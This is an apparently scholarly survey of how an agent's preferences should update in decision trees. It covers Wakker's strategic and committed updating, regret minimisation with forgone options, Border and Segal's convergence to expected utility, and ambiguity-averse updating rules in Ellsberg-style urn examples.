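Suppose the agent can stop before the coin toss and take $45. She values this at 28.5 and the best plan that involves the toss, XA, at only 26.0, so she should stop. But she goes on by mistake, and the coin lands heads. What does she now prefer?

Under strategic updating, the decision to go on is a past decision, so she drops the $45 and keeps the original six strategies. She ranks X above Z and Z above Y, as before. If she also left the past decision open, she could pair each option at node 1 with stopping. Every option would then be worth 28.5, and she would be indifferent among X, Y and Z because she could have avoided all three. Strategic updating therefore gives a sensible ranking here only with Wakker's restriction.

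The restriction also matters to an economist who wants to learn her preferences by taking options away. Suppose stopping pays only $40.25. With X available, she goes on, because XA is worth as much to her as about $40.47 for certain. The economist then removes X to find out whether she prefers Y or Z. The best remaining plan with the toss is ZB, worth $40, so she stops, and he doesn't learn which she would choose. Wakker says that the economist must remove such superior alternatives before a choice at node 1 can reveal anything, so here he has to withdraw the $40.25 along with X.

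Committed updating has a problem earlier. It takes the counterfactual choice from the best plan, which is to stop for $45, but that plan doesn't determine what to hold fixed. If a plan covers only the nodes the agent reaches, this one contains no choice at node 2. If a plan is a strategy, which also covers nodes the agent never reaches, then six strategies begin with stopping. All six pay $45 and tie for best, but three include A and three include B.

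One repair is to use the best plan among those that reach the node. That plan is XA, so the agent holds A fixed and ranks X above Y and Y above Z. The repair changes nothing at nodes that the best overall plan reaches, and it requires no information about what she was thinking. But the original case for the committed rule was that she had resolved to take A, and the repair weakens that case because an agent who meant to stop had made no such resolution.

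The other repair is to use the plan she had when she went on. If she forgot about the $45 and meant to carry out XA, the result is the same. If she meant to take the $40 however the coin landed, she holds B fixed and takes Z. The two repairs can therefore disagree about which option she should take, whereas in the original tree the committed and strategic rules disagreed only about options she would reject. If she went on through a slip, with no plan, the second repair cannot be applied.

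It matters when the agent notices her mistake. If she notices before the toss, she can plan again from there. She chooses XA, and under both repairs she holds A fixed. If she notices only after heads, she has to ask what she would have done after tails. If she would have taken B, she does better with Z, because X would leave her with XB. But she may think that she would have noticed the mistake after tails too and applied the same rule there. Under the first repair, she would then have held X fixed at node 2 and taken A, so she is right to assume A at node 1. The first repair is therefore the better general rule, but the second is better when there is good evidence of a different intention.

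### The same menu in two trees

In a second example, the agent first chooses between two trees, each of which starts with a fair coin toss. In either tree, if the coin lands heads, she reaches node 1 and chooses between Y and Z. If it lands tails, she gets A in the first tree and B in the second, with no further choice.

| Tree she chose | Value of Y | Value of Z | Choice at node 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
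| First (A after tails) | 24.2 | 23.9 | Y |
| Second (B after tails) | 23.9 | 25.7 | Z |

The agent sees the same menu after heads in both trees, but takes Y in the first and Z in the second. Committed and strategic updating both give this result, because neither tree contains a counterfactual decision.

But they agree only if the choice of tree counts as a past decision. Her best plan at the start is to choose the second tree and then take Z. Suppose she has chosen the first tree by mistake. If she took her counterfactual choice from that plan, she would hold B fixed and therefore take Z, even though tails could only have given her A in the first tree. She would end up with ZA when YA was available and better. The committed rule therefore needs Wakker's restriction too.

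A single tree could instead offer Y and Z at node 1 and both A and B at node 2. The agent has the same four strategies (YA, ZA, YB and ZB) in both problems. The only difference is that with two trees she chooses between A and B before the toss, whereas with one tree she chooses after it, and only if the coin lands tails.

Her best plan is ZB in either case, but the value of Y after heads can differ. If she chose the second tree, she has already settled on B, and Y is worth 23.9. In the single tree, strategic updating values Y at 24.2, because she could have planned A to go with it. Committed updating values it at 23.9, because it treats her planned choice of B as if she had made it before the toss.

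Whether that is reasonable depends on how much a plan settles before she has to act on it. If she had given an employee irrevocable instructions to take B after tails, her choice would have been a past decision, and both rules would value Y at 23.9. A private intention can be revoked, but after heads she can no more change what she would have done after tails than she could recall the employee.

### Should declined options count?

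When the agent treats her past decisions as fixed, she also ignores the options she declined. But if what she would have received after tails can affect her preferences after heads, why shouldn't the $45 she turned down affect them too?

An agent who rejects consequentialism, as Sarin and Wakker define it, need only accept that her choices may depend on risks forgone in the past. This leaves open whether they may also depend on offers she refused.

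Those offers play no role in Machina's idea of borne risk. Before the toss, the agent in the first example bore a risk of landing on tails, but once she had gone on, she had no chance of receiving the $45. V depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes under each strategy, and the $45 has zero probability under the six strategies that involve the toss. She would therefore rank X, Y and Z the same way if she had turned down $45,000.

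Gul and Lantto's weak consequentialism gives declined options a small role. It applies only when a gamble that was best among all the initial options, including those later declined, is still available. In the first example, the best option was the sure $45, which is no longer available, so the condition does not restrict her choice at node 1.

A person might still care about the earlier choice. Someone who refused $45 and then won nothing would probably feel worse than someone who was never offered the $45. To include this feeling, a theorist has to let a plan's value depend on what else was available, which V does not do.

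### Regret and the options left behind

Theories of regret do this. A plan's regret in a given state of the world is the best payoff available in that state minus the plan's own payoff. Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the plan whose largest regret across all states is smallest. In a decision tree, she must also decide which plans to compare with. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, asked whether the comparison should include forgone opportunities, meaning plans that the agent's own earlier actions have put out of reach.

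Halpern and Leung's example is a student with an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The exam may be hard or easy. If it is hard, two days of study will put her well ahead of her classmates, while no study will put her well behind them. If it is easy, study makes no difference. The table uses illustrative payoffs that meet their conditions.

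| Plan | Payoff if hard | Payoff if easy | Largest regret, comparing all three plans | Largest regret, comparing only the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 6 | 0 | 5 | not compared |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Play both days | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

On the first day she compares all three plans. Playing and then studying has the smallest maximum regret, so she plays. On the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible. If she drops that plan from the comparison, studying has a maximum regret of 2 and playing only 1, so she plays again. If she keeps it, studying still has a maximum regret of 3 and playing 4, so she studies as planned.

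Her preference changes overnight even though she has learned nothing about the exam. She no longer compares her options with 6, the best payoff that was available on a hard exam. The 2 she gets by playing on both days looks poor next to 6, but almost as good as the 3 she could still get by studying. Halpern and Leung offer this as an explanation of procrastination.

Foresight alone doesn't help her. A sophisticated student knows on the first day that if she plays then, she won't study on the second. She therefore chooses between studying on both days, with a maximum regret of 5, and playing on both, with a maximum regret of 4. With these payoffs, she plays on both days.

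Halpern and Leung call the student's change of mind a preference reversal, which occurs when a plan that was among the best at one point is still possible later but no longer among the best. They prove that an agent who minimises regret never has a preference reversal if she learns nothing new and always compares her options with the same set of plans. Under these conditions, each plan's regret stays the same. Some plans become impossible as she moves through the tree, but the plan with the lowest regret still has the lowest regret among those that remain.

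They also use a pair of trees to show that she can't ignore the forgone plans. If she first moves left, she faces the same choice in both trees. One option pays 1 in the first state of the world and 2 in the second, and the other pays 2.1 and 1. The trees differ only in what she would have received by moving right: 3 and 0 in the first tree, 0 and 3 in the second. At the start, her best plan in the first tree is to go left and take the 2.1 and 1, while in the second it is to go left and take the 1 and 2. If she forgets the option on the right after moving left, she can't tell the trees apart and must abandon her plan in one of them.

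This resembles the earlier example in which Y was better in one tree and Z in the other, except that these trees differ in what the agent declined rather than in what chance would have brought. Someone who ranks plans by V would make the same choice after moving left in both of Halpern and Leung's trees, provided her probabilities were the same.

When the agent does learn something new, keeping the forgone plans is no longer enough. Suppose that each of her plans has a regret of 5 if the exam is easy, but that if it is hard, one has a regret of 3 and another has 1. Before she knows whether the exam is hard, both plans have a maximum regret of 5 and are equally good. Once she learns that it is hard, the plan with a regret of 3 is no longer among the best.

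Halpern and Leung's condition excludes such cases. It applies to an agent who considers several probability distributions p, each with a weight α between 0 and 1 that reflects how seriously she takes it. She judges each plan by its highest weighted expected regret. For any event E that she might learn about, the condition requires that

regret now = max over p of α [p(E) × regret given E + p(not E) × regret given not E]

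It also requires that any regret she would have in E raise the total above what the other event contributes by itself. In the two-exam case, the plan with a regret of 3 fails this second requirement, because its regret on a hard exam adds nothing to the 5. If the condition holds and she keeps the forgone plans in the comparison, she has no preference reversals. An agent with a single probability distribution always meets the condition. She doesn't need to remember the forgone plans either, because the best payoffs add the same expected amount to the regret of every plan and cancel out, so she maximises expected utility.

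The condition is a form of separability across events, which the agent in Wakker's tree lacks. To carry out her plan, she must therefore remember what would have happened if the coin had landed tails, though she can forget the $45 she declined. The regret minimiser must remember what she declined to carry out hers, but can forget what she would have received in states she now knows to be false, since regret in those states no longer enters her calculation.

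This makes it hard to say in general whether declined options should count. Counting them would give an agent who cares only about outcomes and their probabilities a reason to depart from a plan she still considers best, and ignoring them would do the same for an agent who cares about regret. Wakker's rule for past decisions is therefore right for the preferences he considers, but it doesn't follow from rejecting consequentialism. It also depends on his assumption of menu independence, which preferences that include regret violate.

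A regret minimiser has practical reasons to forget some of the options she declined. Halpern and Leung mention someone who compares the jobs now open to her with those she might have had if she had chosen another career years ago. The list of such jobs has no obvious end, and she could be accused of honouring sunk costs if she kept them all in the comparison. They suggest that an agent might give recently forgone opportunities more weight than distant ones. That would keep the comparison manageable, but the benchmark would shift over time, and their guarantee against preference reversals assumes a fixed one.

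## Preferences at nodes that were very unlikely to be reached

The agent in Wakker's tree had an even chance of reaching node 1. Suppose instead that the coin is biased, so that heads has only a small probability p, and it lands heads. Border and Segal (1994) concluded in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* that if an agent is dynamically consistent and her preferences are smooth, then after a sufficiently unlikely event she ranks her options almost exactly as some expected utility maximiser would. One might have expected her preferences to be further from expected utility than with a fair coin, because almost all of her original plan concerns a branch that did not happen.

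### Why smooth preferences look linear up close

The argument starts with a tree that has no counterfactual decision. The agent gets some option R if E happens and a fixed gamble C if it does not. As p falls towards zero, every strategy RC becomes almost the same gamble as C, whatever R is. Border and Segal assume that V is differentiable, so close to C it is nearly linear in probabilities, just as a short enough piece of a smooth curve looks straight. A value that is linear in probabilities is an expected utility. So, for small p,

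V(RC) ≈ V(C) + p [u_C(R) − u_C(C)]

where u_C(R) is the average, over the outcomes of R, of a utility function u_C. Machina called this function the local utility function at C. The error in the approximation shrinks faster than p, and V(C) is the same for every R, so the agent's ranking at node 1 approaches the ranking by u_C(R).

An invented agent makes this concrete. She values a gamble at

V = m² + 60s²

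where m is its average payoff in dollars and s is the average of the square root of its payoff. Let A again be an even chance of $100 or nothing, and B $40 for sure. A is worth 50² + 60 × 5² = 4000, and B is worth 40² + 60 × 40 = 4000, so she is indifferent between them. But a coin toss between A and B is worth only 3949, so she is not an expected utility maximiser. If tails gives her A, then

V(RA) = 4000 + p [100m + 600s − 8000] + p² [(m − 50)² + 60(s − 5)²]

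where m and s now describe R. The part multiplied by p is an expected utility calculation with the local utility function u_A(x) = 100x + 600√x. Everything that departs from expected utility is multiplied by p², which is a hundred times smaller than p when p is 1%.

For very small p, she behaves like an expected utility maximiser, but her local utility function still depends on what she would have received on tails. She finds an even chance of $100 or nothing as good as $41.40 for sure if she would have received A, but only as good as $38.54 for sure if she would have received B.

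An approximation of V supports a statement about preferences only if similar value functions represent similar preferences. A theorem in Border and Segal's paper establishes this, and economists have since used it for other purposes. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) restates the theorem with the condition that the preference be locally strict, meaning that whenever one option is at least as good as another, arbitrarily small changes to the two can make the first strictly better. This rules out whole regions of indifference. *Recovering utility* (2023), by the same three economists, explains the idea behind the notion of closeness, which is that agents with similar preferences should make similar choices. *Decision theory and the “almost implies near” phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) proves a related result outside decision trees.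 It shows that someone who almost satisfies the axioms of expected utility has a utility function close to one of the standard form, and it calculates how close.

### An awkward result for non-expected utility

A person's present situation was extremely unlikely when judged from early in her life. Wakker describes the implication that preferences should converge to expected utility in the long run, because the current state becomes less and less likely from the prior point of view. A resolute agent who made her plan long ago should therefore have almost no Allais preferences left.

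This is awkward for someone who gave up consequentialism to keep such preferences. She can have them at the start of the tree, but they have mostly gone by the time anyone offers her a choice between gambles. Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) argue more generally, in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, that if a model's properties are appealing before updating, it would be odd for that appeal to disappear afterwards.

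A defender of resolute choice might welcome the result, since it could save her much work. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) presents Machina's method of updating as a way to avoid evaluating a huge number of strategies separately, and refers to Border and Segal for some of the method's features and limits. At a very unlikely node, the agent could get nearly the right answer by folding back the rest of the tree with u_C, but she would still need to remember C to know which utility function to use.

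### Preferences with kinks

The theorem does not cover rank-dependent preferences because of the kinks Machina identified in them. The original agent in Wakker's tree has such preferences, and for this agent the effect of lowering p depends on the payoffs.

Suppose she holds A fixed and considers an even chance of a small increase in her payoff at node 1. Under expected utility with a smooth utility function, this chance should count half as much as the same increase for certain. The table shows the ratio for this agent as p falls.

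| Probability of reaching node 1 | Payoff below $100 | Payoff above $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 69% |
| 10% | 49% | 71% |
| 1% | 50% | 67% |
| Limit as p goes to zero | 50% | 66% |

Below $100, her preferences converge, as expected from the theorem. Because of A, her overall chance of getting more than a given sum in this range stays close to 50%, and w is smooth near 50%. She can get more than $100 only at node 1, so above $100 the relevant probabilities are close to zero, where w is infinitely steep and is not approximately linear at any scale.

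Anyone who uses this weighting function can therefore avoid the paradox, at least for some choices. But this depends on how w behaves at probabilities near zero, and Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only between 0.05 and 0.95. Basing a defence of non-expected utility on the curve's shape outside that range would be rash.

Segal (1997), in *Dynamic consistency and reference points*, argued that an agent can have preferences at every node that satisfy reduction and dynamic consistency and yet do not converge to expected utility. The updated preferences must, he argued, have one affine indifference curve, meaning that any mixture of two gambles on the curve also lies on it, but the other curves are unrestricted. He connected this to reference points, the standards against which people judge outcomes as gains or losses. His result suggests that the paradox depends on how much one requires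 of updated preferences beyond carrying out the plan.

### Wakker's example with two tied plans

Wakker found that putting a decision back into the counterfactual branch can also block convergence, even when V is smooth. Node 1 offers X, Y and Z, and node 2 offers A and B, but the gambles are new. Y is an even mixture of X and Z with $1 added to every outcome. For every small p, the agent is indifferent between the plans XA and ZB and strictly prefers both to the other four.

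Strategic updating values each option together with its best companion, so it ranks X and Z equally and both above Y. No expected utility maximiser who likes money can have this ranking. If X and Z are equally good, an even mixture of them is as good as either, so Y, which is that mixture plus a dollar, is better than both.

Wakker uses small changes in the payoffs to defend the tie between X and Z against the suspicion that it is an artefact of the strategic formula. If every payoff in X rose by a cent, XA would be the only best plan, so a dynamically consistent agent would choose X over Y and Z at node 1. If every payoff in Z rose by a cent instead, she would choose Z. Since this is true for any increase, however small, it is natural to treat X and Z as equally good.

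The appendix to Wakker's paper shows how an agent could have such preferences. She is indifferent between A and B but has different local utility functions near them. Under u_A, X is as good as A, and both are better than B, Z and Y. Under u_B, Z is as good as B, and both are better than A, X and Y. Wakker lets expected utility hold exactly in a small region around each of the two gambles, so that she remains indifferent between XA and ZB as p changes. In the simplest case, which he recommends for a first reading, X is the same gamble as A and Z is the same as B. He also allows all the gambles to be different, because this matters for one version of dynamic consistency that Border and Segal discuss.

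The invented agent with V = m² + 60s² fits the simple case. Her stakes are small, so the bonus in Y has to be ten cents instead of a dollar. Near B her local utility function is u_B(x) = 80x + 759√x, and the averages are:

| Option at node 1 | Average of u_A | Average of u_B |
|---|---|---|
| X, an even chance of $100 or nothing | 8000 | 7795 |
| Y, an even mixture of X and Z plus 10 cents | 7958 | 7969 |
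| Z, $40 for sure | 7795 | 8000 |

XA gives her the gamble A whatever p is, and ZB always gives her $40, so both are worth exactly 4000. With a fair coin, YB is worth 3996, YA 3993, and XB and ZA 3949 each. As p falls, all four get closer to 4000 but never reach it. For very small p, YA falls short of 4000 by about 42p and YB by about 31p. Her strategic ranking is therefore the same whether p is one in a million or one in two.

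### Why no expected utility ranking comes close

A ranking could violate expected utility and still be the limit of rankings that satisfy it. Wakker rules this out by deriving a cycle. Write X+ for X with the bonus added to every payoff. Under strategic updating, the agent strictly prefers X+ to Z, and Z to Y. Suppose that her ranking were the limit of a sequence of expected utility rankings, all of which prefer more money to less. Any ranking far enough along the sequence would have to agree with her about these two strict preferences. It would then also have to satisfy the following:

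1. Z is better than Y, as just stated.
2. Y is better than an even mixture of X+ and Z. Y adds the bonus to both halves of the mixture, and this gamble adds it only to the half that comes from X.
3. The even mixture of X+ and Z is better than Z, because X+ is better than Z and an expected utility maximiser always ranks a mixture of two gambles between them.

So Z would be better than Y, Y better than the mixture, and the mixture better than Z. No ranking can contain such a cycle, so there is no such sequence.

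### Committed updating and the role of the tie

Under committed updating, the agent's preferences still converge to expected utility as p falls, because the rule fixes one counterfactual choice and Border and Segal's argument then applies unchanged. If she planned XA, she holds A fixed and her ranking approaches the one given by u_A, which puts X first, then Y, then Z. If she planned ZB, it approaches the one given by u_B, which is the reverse. Which ranking she approaches therefore depends on an arbitrary choice between two tied plans.

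Under strategic updating, she ranks each option R in the limit by the larger of u_A(R) − u_A(A) and u_B(R) − u_B(B). Each difference is an expected utility minus a constant, but the larger of two such functions is generally not an expected utility.

The example needs A and B to be exactly tied. Suppose B paid the invented agent $39.99 instead of $40. Once p fell below about 3.4%, strategic updating would rank Y above Z, as expected utility requires when X is better than Z. Below about 0.7%, A would be the best option to combine even with Z, and the two rules would give every option the same value. The same happens in any finite tree if one counterfactual option is better than all the others, however slightly. When p is small enough, the agent's choice at node 2 matters so much more to the value of her whole plan that no option at node 1 can justify a worse choice at node 2.

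Wakker's example therefore disproves the claim that strategic updating always leads to expected utility, although strategic updating still does so in a smooth finite tree without such a tie. Someone who finds the long-run result paradoxical can't rely on strategic updating to remove it in general. At any given p, a near-tie has the same effect as a tie. For example, with B at $39.99 and a 10% chance of heads, the agent still ranks Z above Y.

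### Trees that grow as time passes

It is doubtful that any of this describes real life. In Border and Segal's argument and in Wakker's example, p falls and nothing else in the tree changes, whereas real situations become unlikely in a different way. Wakker points out that if more uncertainty is resolved before the agent reaches node 1, it is natural to suppose that new chance and decision nodes also appear elsewhere in the tree.

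Suppose a woman could have become either a teacher or an engineer at 25, depending on a single job application, and she became a teacher. Her exact position at 50 was very unlikely when she was 25, because so much else could have happened in her teaching career. But an engineering career would also have had 25 years of promotions, layoffs and decisions. The counterfactual branch therefore changed too as her own position became less likely, so there is no single gamble C for her plans to approach.

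She has also been spending money throughout. In the trees used in both arguments, payoffs come only at the end, and Wakker notes that consumption before then complicates the analysis further. He concludes that theorists who give up consequentialism, and expected utility with it, can say little in general about what the updated preferences will be.

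## Updating when probabilities are unknown

In Wakker's trees, the agent knows the chance of every outcome. Often people don't, and an agent who dislikes relying on unknown chances can violate separability for that reason alone. Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a widely used model of ambiguity aversion, maxmin expected utility. The agent has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one. She calculates the expected utility of an act f under each distribution q in the set, and values the act at the lowest result:

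V(f) = min over q in C of E_q[u(f)]

An act here is a list of what she receives in each state of the world. If C contains only one distribution, she maximises expected utility.

### An urn with 80 balls of uncertain colour

Hanany and Klibanoff use an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow. Their agent considers anything from 30 to 50 red balls possible, so the probability of red, q, lies between 1/4 and 5/12. Someone draws a ball and tells her whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she bets on black or on red. Suppose a winning bet pays $36 and she cares only about her average payoff in the worst case.

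The problem comes in two versions, which differ only in what she gets if the ball is yellow. Before the draw, she values her plans as follows:

| If the ball is yellow | Plan to bet on black | Plan to bet on red | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets nothing | $12 | $9 | Black |
| She gets $36 | $21 | $24 | Red |

When yellow pays nothing, black wins with a known chance of one third, while red's chance might be as low as one quarter. When yellow pays $36, the plan to bet on red wins on red or yellow, with a known chance of two thirds. The plan to bet on black then wins on black or yellow, with a chance of 1 − q, which might be as low as 7/12. In both versions she prefers the known chance, as in the choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

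Now she learns that the ball is not yellow. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, which theorists call full Bayesian updating. The probability of black becomes

(1/3) / (1/3 + q)

which ranges from 4/9 with 50 red balls to 4/7 with 30. In the worst case, a bet on black is now worth $16 and a bet on red about $15.43. She therefore bets on black in both versions and abandons her plan when yellow pays $36. By her original ranking, this costs her $3.

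In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler studied a family of update rules that includes full Bayesian updating and maximum likelihood updating. Maximum likelihood updating applies Bayes' rule only to the distributions that gave the observed event the highest probability. Here that means assuming 50 red balls, so red has a probability of 5/9 and the agent bets on red in both versions. This time she abandons her plan when yellow pays nothing.

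Wakker describes the rules in their 1993 paper as assuming fixed counterfactual outcomes that are either very good or very bad. Suppose the agent with the urn ranks her bets by V as if yellow would have paid the best prize, $36. Her worst case is then that the urn has as few yellow balls as possible, and so 50 red ones. Maximum likelihood updating selects this same distribution. If she assumes instead that yellow would have paid nothing, her worst case is 30 red balls, and she prefers black. Each assumption is correct in one version of the problem, so an agent who always makes the same assumption will abandon her plan in the other version. Committed updating avoids this by using the amount that yellow would really have paid.

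### Keeping only some of the distributions

Hanany and Klibanoff's remedy is to apply Bayes' rule to only part of the set. Which part depends on the event, the acts that were available and the act the agent chose. The rule that keeps as many distributions as possible has three steps:

1. Find the distributions under which, given the event, the chosen act does at least as well as every available act with the same outcomes outside the event.
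2. Find the lowest value that the chosen act has, given the event, under any of these distributions.
3. Keep every distribution in the original set that gives the chosen act at least this value, and apply Bayes' rule to each.

When yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on black. That bet does at least as well as a bet on red if the urn has no more than 40 red balls, so she keeps the distributions with 30 to 40 red balls. Black is then worth at least $18 and red might be worth only $15.43, so she bets on black as planned. When yellow pays $36, she keeps the distributions with 40 to 50 red balls and bets on red.

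Both sets contain the distribution with 40 red balls. She could use that distribution in both versions, which would make her indifferent between the two bets and willing to follow either plan. To rule this out, Hanany and Klibanoff add a hedge that pays 19/36 of the prize, here $19, on either black or red and leaves the yellow payment unchanged. Before the draw, the hedge is worth $11.08 when yellow pays nothing and $23.25 when yellow pays $36, so her best plans are still the ones worth $12 and $24.

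After the draw, however, her chosen bet must be at least as good as a sure $19, so the probability of its colour must be at least 19/36. She must therefore discard the distributions with 36 or more red balls if yellow pays nothing, and those with 44 or fewer if yellow pays $36. No distribution remains in both versions, although she learns the same thing in each.

Hanany and Klibanoff proved that a consistent update rule for maxmin preferences must depend on which other acts were available, as well as on the event and the chosen act. The only earlier rule they knew of with this feature was Wakker's.

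By contrast, the agent's updated preferences need not depend on which act she chose. In another of their examples, several acts tie for best. After learning that one of the first two of three states has occurred, the agent gives the first state a probability between 0.125 and 0.6 if she chose one of the tied acts, and between 0.6 and 0.78 if she chose another. She can instead keep only the distributions she would have kept whichever tied act she had chosen. Her preferences then do not depend on how she broke the tie, but in this example she is left with a probability of exactly 0.6 and no ambiguity.

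### What the consistency axiom compares

Let B be the set of available acts and g the act the agent chose from it before learning E. Hanany and Klibanoff's axiom of dynamic consistency is:

If f is in B and f = g outside E, then g ≽ f given E, g and B.

The symbol ≽ means "is at least as good as". In Wakker's tree, g is XA, and the acts that agree with it outside E are YA and ZA. So the axiom, like committed updating, holds the counterfactual choice fixed at A. But it requires only that X be at least as good as Y and Z, whereas committed updating also ranks Y against Z.

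Hanany and Klibanoff considered a stronger axiom that preserves the original ranking of all available acts that agree with g outside E. The axiom comes close to requiring agreement with the prior ranking, and they proved that no update rule can satisfy it while keeping preferences in the maxmin form.

Their counterexample uses the same urn, with yellow paying $1. The agent can choose any payments a on black and b on red for which 4a + 3b is at most 29, and she chooses $5 on black and $3 on red. Before the draw, two other acts were equally good: $4.25 on black with $4 on red, and $5.75 on black with $2 on red. After she learns that the ball is not yellow, her choice remains at least as good as both only if the lowest probability she gives to black is exactly 4/7. Before the draw, she was also indifferent between $4 on black with $3 on red and $6.75 on black with nothing on red, since each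 was worth $2.50. With a probability of 4/7 for black, they are worth $3.57 and $3.86, so she is no longer indifferent.

The original indifference depended on the $1 for yellow. Her worst case is few red balls if red pays more than yellow, and many red balls if red pays less. A maxmin agent who has excluded yellow can compare red's payment only with black's, so the $1 can't determine the worst case she uses in her ranking.

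### Budgets and trees

Hanany and Klibanoff use the example of a fixed budget, in which staking more on one event means staking less on another, to defend the restriction to acts that agree outside E. A decision tree has no such budget. The agent can combine any option at node 1 with any option at node 2, so holding A fixed rules out combinations such as ZB but none of the options at node 1. The budget example is a good reason to leave out an option that would have required her to give up something on the other branch, but it doesn't show that she should evaluate Z in combination with A rather than with B.

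The urn trees can't settle this either, because they contain no counterfactual decision. Another of Hanany and Klibanoff's examples contains one, and with slightly different payoffs it reproduces the disagreement in Wakker's tree. An urn contains red and black balls in completely unknown proportions. Before a ball is drawn, a fair coin toss determines which choice the agent faces.

- After heads, she can take X, which pays $102 on red; Y, which pays $98 on red; or Z, which is $50 for sure.
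- After tails, she can take A, which pays $102 on black, or B, which is $50 for sure.

XA is worth $51 whatever the urn contains, because the two bets hedge each other. ZB is worth $50 and YA is worth $49 in the worst case. The other three plans could be worth as little as $25, because each bets on only one colour. Under committed updating, X is worth $51, Y $49 and Z $25. Strategic updating raises Z to $50, above Y. The agent treats known probabilities exactly as an expected utility maximiser would, so ambiguity alone can make the two rules give different rankings.

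Hanany and Klibanoff's axiom allows her to rank Y and Z in either order, because it requires only that she take X as planned. After heads, their three-step rule keeps every distribution that gives red at least a 49% chance, which makes X and Z worth $50 each and Y about $48. She could instead keep only the distributions that give red at least a 60% chance, which would make X worth $61.20, Y $58.80 and Z $50. She takes X in both cases.

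### Planning around a change of mind

Siniscalchi lets the agent change her mind and asks how she should plan for it. He adopts consistent planning, a version of Strotz's sophisticated choice. In his main example, she updates every distribution, so she always bets on black after learning "not yellow". Before the draw, she can take a safe bet instead of waiting.

Suppose the safe bet on the 120-ball urn pays $18 on black or red, with the yellow payment unchanged. If yellow pays nothing, the safe bet is worth $10.50. Waiting is worth $12, because she wants to bet on black and will do so, so she waits. If yellow pays $36, the safe bet is worth $22.50. Waiting would be worth $24 if she could rely on herself to bet on red, but she knows she will bet on black, which makes waiting worth only $21. She therefore takes the safe bet.

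Economists usually describe such an agent as several selves playing a game, but Siniscalchi shows that this is unnecessary. Suppose yellow pays $36. At the start, the agent values a tree that offers both red and black exactly as much as one that offers only black, and she prefers a tree that offers only red. An observer can infer from this that she expects to choose black when both are available. Like Wakker, Siniscalchi learns about a later preference by changing the options before anything happens. But Wakker's agent can rely on her plan, so her choices reveal how well an option fits with the other branch, whereas Siniscalchi's agent can't, so her ranking of trees reveals what she will want when she reaches the later choice.

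Like the sophisticated Rhoda, she would pay to avoid information, in this case up to $3 not to hear whether the ball is yellow before she bets. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, regard this as an embarrassing aversion to information. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that she is paying to commit herself to red and isn't averse to information, since hearing about yellow would do her no harm if she could commit to a complete plan. This describes her motive fairly, but she still loses money by her own original ranking, and an agent who follows one of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules doesn't.

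### The tree as the agent sees it

The title of Siniscalchi's reply refers to three things a theorist might want: consequentialism, dynamic consistency and a full range of attitudes to ambiguity. Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism, and Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency. In 2003, Epstein and Schneider proposed restricting the attitudes instead. They require the set of distributions to be rectangular with respect to the information the agent will receive. If one distribution in the set gives a probability for "not yellow" and another gives one for black given "not yellow", the set must also contain a distribution that combines the two.

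The set for the 120-ball urn fails this test. If 50 balls are red, the probability of "not yellow" is 3/4. If 30 are red, the probability of black given "not yellow" is 4/7. Multiplying these gives black a probability of 3/7, which would mean about 51 black balls, but the agent knows that the urn has 40. The only rectangular sets that keep the probability of black at one third contain a single distribution, and an agent with such a set has no aversion to ambiguity.

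Hill thinks ambiguity and dynamic consistency no longer conflict once consistency applies to the contingencies the agent envisages. Suppose she thinks she might hear nothing instead of "yellow" or "not yellow". Her initial choice between black and red is then a plan for two situations, hearing "not yellow" and hearing nothing. She may prefer black in the first and red in the second. Whichever bet she prefers at the start will then match her preference in one of them, which Hill counts as consistent.

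Hill proves that if the agent really expects only the two messages, her distributions must have essentially the rectangular form. An agent who makes Ellsberg's choices must therefore have some other tree in mind. By similar reasoning, he concludes that she will turn down information only if it would compromise other information she had expected to receive.

This is persuasive when nobody has told the agent what she will learn, as with his investor waiting for news of a drug trial. It is harder to accept for the urn. Suppose the person running the draw announces that 40 balls are black and that he will tell her only whether the drawn ball is yellow. If she believes him on both points, she can satisfy Hill's condition only by settling on one exact number for the red balls. It is strange for a promise about what she will hear later to remove her uncertainty about what is in the urn now. Al-Najjar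 and Weinstein object to rectangular sets on related grounds, arguing that a theory of rational choice shouldn't set aside ordinary kinds of information because they cause trouble for it.

### Sunk costs and beliefs that depend on a prize

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to agents who keep to their plans. Suppose yellow pays $36 if the agent pays a fee before the draw, and nothing otherwise. If she doesn't pay the fee, her best plan is to bet on black, worth $12. If she does, her best plan is to bet on red, worth $24 minus the fee. She therefore pays any fee below $12.

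Now suppose the ball is not yellow. If the fee was $11, she paid it and bets on red. If it was $13, she refused and bets on black. She has the same information and the same choice of bets in both cases, and her bet can't change what she has paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that she is letting a sunk cost affect her decision, an error that economists teach undergraduates to avoid.

Siniscalchi replies that the fee has no direct effect on the agent's later preferences. It only determines whether she chooses the tree in which yellow pays $36. If the fee were zero, she would still bet on red in that tree and on black in the other. So the comparison with sunk costs adds nothing to the complaint that she isn't a consequentialist, and her defenders already admit that she isn't.

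But Siniscalchi shares another of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's worries, that such an agent distorts her beliefs to suit her plan. In his example, she knows that one third of the balls are black and that no more than one third are red. If yellow pays nothing, she plans to bet on black, and Hanany and Klibanoff's three-step rule keeps all her distributions after she learns that the ball is not yellow. If yellow pays the prize, betting on red is one of her best plans, but to follow it after the same news she must discard every distribution except the one with equal numbers of each colour. She therefore faces ambiguity in one tree and none in the other, though she has learned the same thing in both. Siniscalchi thinks this is a lot to accept for the sake of dynamic consistency, because theorists usually take ambiguity to depend on how much information a person has.

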